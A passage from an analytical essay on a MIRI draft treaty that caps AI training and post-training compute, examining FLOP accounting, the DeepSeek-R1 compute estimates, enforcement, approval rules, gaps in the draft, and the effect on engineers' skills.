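The draft counts FLOP either in the format the chips used or as the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever total is higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower a developer's count.

### Why old models get a lower limit

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Many of these models' weights are public, and nobody can recall them now that thousands of people have downloaded them. Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty can't stop people from using these models but can prevent large modifications, because those take a lot of chips.

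MIRI gives no calculation for the 10^23 limit on post-training, but it explains the 10^24 limit in more detail. It says that no one knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict a model's loss rather than what it can do, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, so it chose a limit well below the compute used to train the largest current models.

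MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, during which better algorithms would loosen the limit. Even at the slow end of the estimates, efficiency triples each year, so after two years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had needed about 9×10^24. Better algorithms would loosen the post-training cap too. Scher and colleagues name a breakthrough that makes much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement, partly because it could come with little warning.

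### What 10^23 FLOP allows

At the speed assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP takes about 1,160 H100-days. A cluster of 16 H100s would need 72 days, and a cluster of 20,000 would need less than an hour and a half.

Ordinary fine-tuning fits easily under the post-training cap. Training Model M on 3 billion tokens takes about 9×10^21 FLOP, which is below even the Monitored Threshold, so the owner could, without asking permission, do the safety fine-tuning that a strict total-compute rule might ban.

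The post-training limit is too low for continued pretraining or large-scale reinforcement learning. Under it, Model M could be trained on about 33 billion new tokens, or 0.2 percent as many as in its pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning used roughly 30 to 110 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Grok 4's probably used more than 2,000 times as much.

The table shows how the amount of practice grows with the cap. Its estimates are based on Llama 3's cluster, speed and failure rate for continued pretraining, and on 10,500 H100s running at 5 to 20 percent of their 16-bit peak for reinforcement learning.

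| Cap on post-training (FLOP) | Continued pretraining on 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions | Reinforcement learning on 10,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (the draft) | 4 hours | 1 or 2 | 13 to 53 hours |
| 10^24 | 42 hours | 14 | 6 to 22 days |
| 10^25 | 18 days | 140 | 2 to 7 months |

Raising the separate cap on post-training would give engineers more practice with retained models, but it would also let those models improve more. Weeks of practice on a large cluster would require a cap of around 10^25, which would also allow reinforcement learning on the scale of Beam's. That run was still improving the model when it ended.

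### DeepSeek-R1 under the limit

DeepSeek's reasoning models are a good test of the limit because DeepSeek published the chip time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took the same chips about 80 more hours, or about 41,000 chip-hours. Producing the fine-tuning examples took another 5,000 chip-hours.

How many FLOP this was depends on how fast the chips ran. The table uses Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning and the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s. That speed is half the 8-bit peak, and they call it optimistic.

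| Assumed speed of each chip | R1-Zero (FLOP) | R1 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of 16-bit peak | 1.8×10^22 | 7×10^21 |
| 20 percent of 16-bit peak | 7×10^22 | 3×10^22 |
| Half of 8-bit peak | 3.6×10^23 | 1.5×10^23 |

At Epoch AI's rates, both runs were under the limit. If inspectors instead multiplied chip time by the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, both would be over it. Other published figures don't settle whether the runs were under the limit. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining, and pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. That puts the reinforcement learning at about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, just over the limit, but the percentage seems to compare chip-hours, which overstates the FLOP of reinforcement learning. MIRI puts R1's total at about 4×10^24 FLOP, which suggests that further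 training used much more than 10^23, though the difference between two rounded numbers is unreliable.

R1-Zero's training was probably within the limit, but it was close enough that the answer depends on how the compute is counted. It would have needed approval, since the draft allows only approved techniques above 10^22 and even the lowest estimate is higher than that. Approval would have been doubtful because this way of training reasoning models was very new.

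R1-Zero also shows that a developer can gain a lot with roughly this much compute if the base model has had little reinforcement learning. Someone could do the same to an openly released base model during a halt. A frontier model would gain almost nothing if its developer had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For Model M, that would be 5×10^25 FLOP, and another 10^23 would increase its reinforcement learning compute by 0.2 percent.

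The post-training cap would be harder to enforce than a cap on frontier pretraining runs. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centers with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. DeepSeek used 512 chips, which falls between the last two figures.

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 72 days, so the rule does much less to enforce that limit. In practice, reaching it would take between one and four years at Epoch AI's rates for reinforcement learning. The chips' combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes also barely holds the weights of the largest open models, though a smaller open model would be much easier to train this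 way.

### Approval, permitted techniques and research limits

A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would first have to report it to the Coalition Technical Body, an agency the agreement would create. The report would include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. Once the run had started, the Technical Body could ask for checkpoints, and it could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

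Article IV, which contains these rules, sets no deadline for a decision, so approval might take much longer than a run of a few hours. Companies may also be reluctant to show their code and data to a rival country's inspectors, even though the inspectors could not take copies away. Staying under 10^22 FLOP avoids both problems, so many engineers would probably do only small runs.

The Technical Body would also approve a list of small changes that the developer could make during the run, and the developer would report each one it made. Some of the changes in earlier cases would suit such a list, such as when Reflection resized its trainer several times and Meta adjusted Llama 3's mixture of text. But OpenAI could not have listed the fix for the PyTorch bug in GPT-4.5's run, since nobody knew the bug was there. Unless the list allowed any bug fix, engineers would have to stop and ask for approval.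 They would still learn to find faults but would have less freedom to try solutions.

Inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on a whitelist. MIRI expects the whitelist to allow algorithms from before the agreement and exclude later ones, since their use would be a sign of illegal research. Arcee's new formula for balancing the load between experts might have failed this check, even though Arcee wanted it only to keep training stable. Engineers would practice using known methods but get very little practice designing new ones.

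Article VIII restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips and better ways to make them. The Technical Body would class each restricted activity as controlled, meaning that researchers could continue under monitoring, or banned. No one could fund, publish or teach banned research.

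The draft allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, so a company could probably post-train Model M as a chemistry assistant within the 10^23 FLOP limit. Running an old recipe at small scale doesn't seem to be restricted research either. But experiments to find the training settings that get the most from each FLOP might be restricted, and frontier teams do many of these before a large run. The ban on teaching could also make it harder to train newcomers, depending on what the Technical Body classed as banned.

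The Technical Body could also slow the network between chips in monitored facilities, so that the chips could run models but not train them. MIRI published a study of this method in July 2026. Engineers at those sites would keep their experience of serving models but would have nowhere to practise synchronous training.

### Gaps in the text

The draft is unclear about whether the 10^23 limit applies to each run or to all the post-training a model receives. Article IV prohibits "any post-training run exceeding" the threshold, which suggests a limit on each run. Ten runs at the limit could then add 10^24 FLOP to Model M, as long as the inspectors approved them. MIRI's explanation, that people may post-train old models "up to" the threshold, sounds more like a limit on the total. If the limit covers a model's lifetime, the owner's engineers could use it up in an afternoon and have nothing to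 practise on for the rest of the halt.

The definitions also don't say whether generating rollouts counts toward the cap, and are less clear on this than the European Commission's guidelines. Most of Beam's chips were generating rollouts, so excluding that compute could allow several times as much reinforcement learning.

Distillation raises a similar question, since a new model pretrained on text that Model M generated would have a limit ten times higher than M's. The draft lists data generation among the methods developers use to create frontier models, so the whitelist could exclude this. However, the definitions leave unclear whether the compute used to generate the text would count toward the new model's total.

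These gaps matter more here than in California's law or the EU's because the penalties are more severe. The draft assumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the data center. A developer whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of five would have to stay far below the limit to be safe.

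### Skills that engineers could still practise

Under the draft, engineers could practise in two ways, by post-training retained models with up to 10^23 FLOP or by pretraining new models with up to 10^24 FLOP. By Meta's scaling law for Llama 3, the best use of 10^24 FLOP is a model of about 70 billion weights trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. On 1,024 H100s at Llama 3's speed, this would take 28 days. A job of that size at Meta failed about every eight hours, so the engineers could expect around 85 interruptions.

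| Pretraining skill | Post-training a retained model, up to 10^23 FLOP | Pretraining a new model, up to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a large run from small ones | Barely exercised | Partly exercised, if the research rules allow the experiments |
| Preparing pretraining data | Barely exercised | Exercised, with a smaller dataset |
| Choosing the architecture and training settings | Barely exercised | Partly exercised, with approved techniques only |
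| Splitting the model over thousands of chips | Exercised, but for hours or days | Partly exercised, since the model is much smaller |
| Surviving hardware failure in synchronous training | Barely exercised | Exercised on about a thousand chips |
| Finding numerical faults from the loss curve | Barely exercised | Exercised, but with limited freedom to make changes |

Pretraining small models would therefore preserve far more of engineers' skills than post-training large existing ones. However, they could practise splitting a very large model over many chips only on a retained model. Neither activity would teach them what goes wrong when a training run uses tens of thousands of chips for several months.

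Exceptions to the limits could give some engineers more practice. The Technical Body may allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, and the United States and China could each veto its decision. Training a large driving model would involve much of the same cluster engineering. The clause doesn't mention the 10^23 limit, so it is unclear whether the owner of a retained model could get an exception for a large safety training run.

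The Technical Body could also change the thresholds, so teams could not count on a fixed allowance from year to year. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

### Objections to the thresholds

Readers who commented on the proposal online criticised the thresholds as both too strict and too hard to enforce. One noted that the EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26, so governments might not accept a ban that starts at 10^24. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen their numbers for political reasons. MIRI replied that its own analysis had focused on safety. The comparison is also a weaker objection than it looks, because the two laws only impose extra duties, while the draft's threshold is meant to keep training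 at a safe level when the point where danger starts is unknown.

Another reader thought the limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster was too low, since 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match the largest current training runs, and proposed about 64. MIRI replied that its training limit is 10^24 FLOP, far below those runs, and that chips can train faster in 8-bit arithmetic than the reader had assumed. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is another reason for the lower number, because 64 H100s would reach it in 18 days at the speed MIRI assumes.

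A reader argued that a superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, about a day's work for one H100, and that a treaty shouldn't rely on enforcing a limit that low because no government could do it. The draft would restrict research that might discover how to train such a system with little compute. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan relies on dangerous AI continuing to need large amounts of compute, and that the success of reasoning models is an early sign that this may be changing. They also leave inference uncapped, because controlling it would take more invasive measures. The owner of Model M could therefore still let it reason for any length of time.

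### Engineers' skills in the drafters' reasoning

Scher and colleagues discuss AI researchers mainly as people governments would need to monitor. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier development. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people were worth trusting with a huge computing budget. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. One model for this is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work.

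The draft mentions tacit knowledge once, in a recommendation to stop it from reaching dangerous groups. Its discussion of breakout time is about chips. Scher and colleagues consider destroying all AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decide that monitoring is enough. An earlier report from the same MIRI team listed human expertise as one way to lengthen breakout time, but the draft says the 10^23 limit is meant to prevent large modifications to old models. If engineers lost their skills as a result, that would be a side effect rather than a stated aim.

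The MIRI draft agreement anticipates that development will resume one day. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. That project would need people who can run a frontier pretraining job, and the draft doesn't specify who would have kept up that skill.
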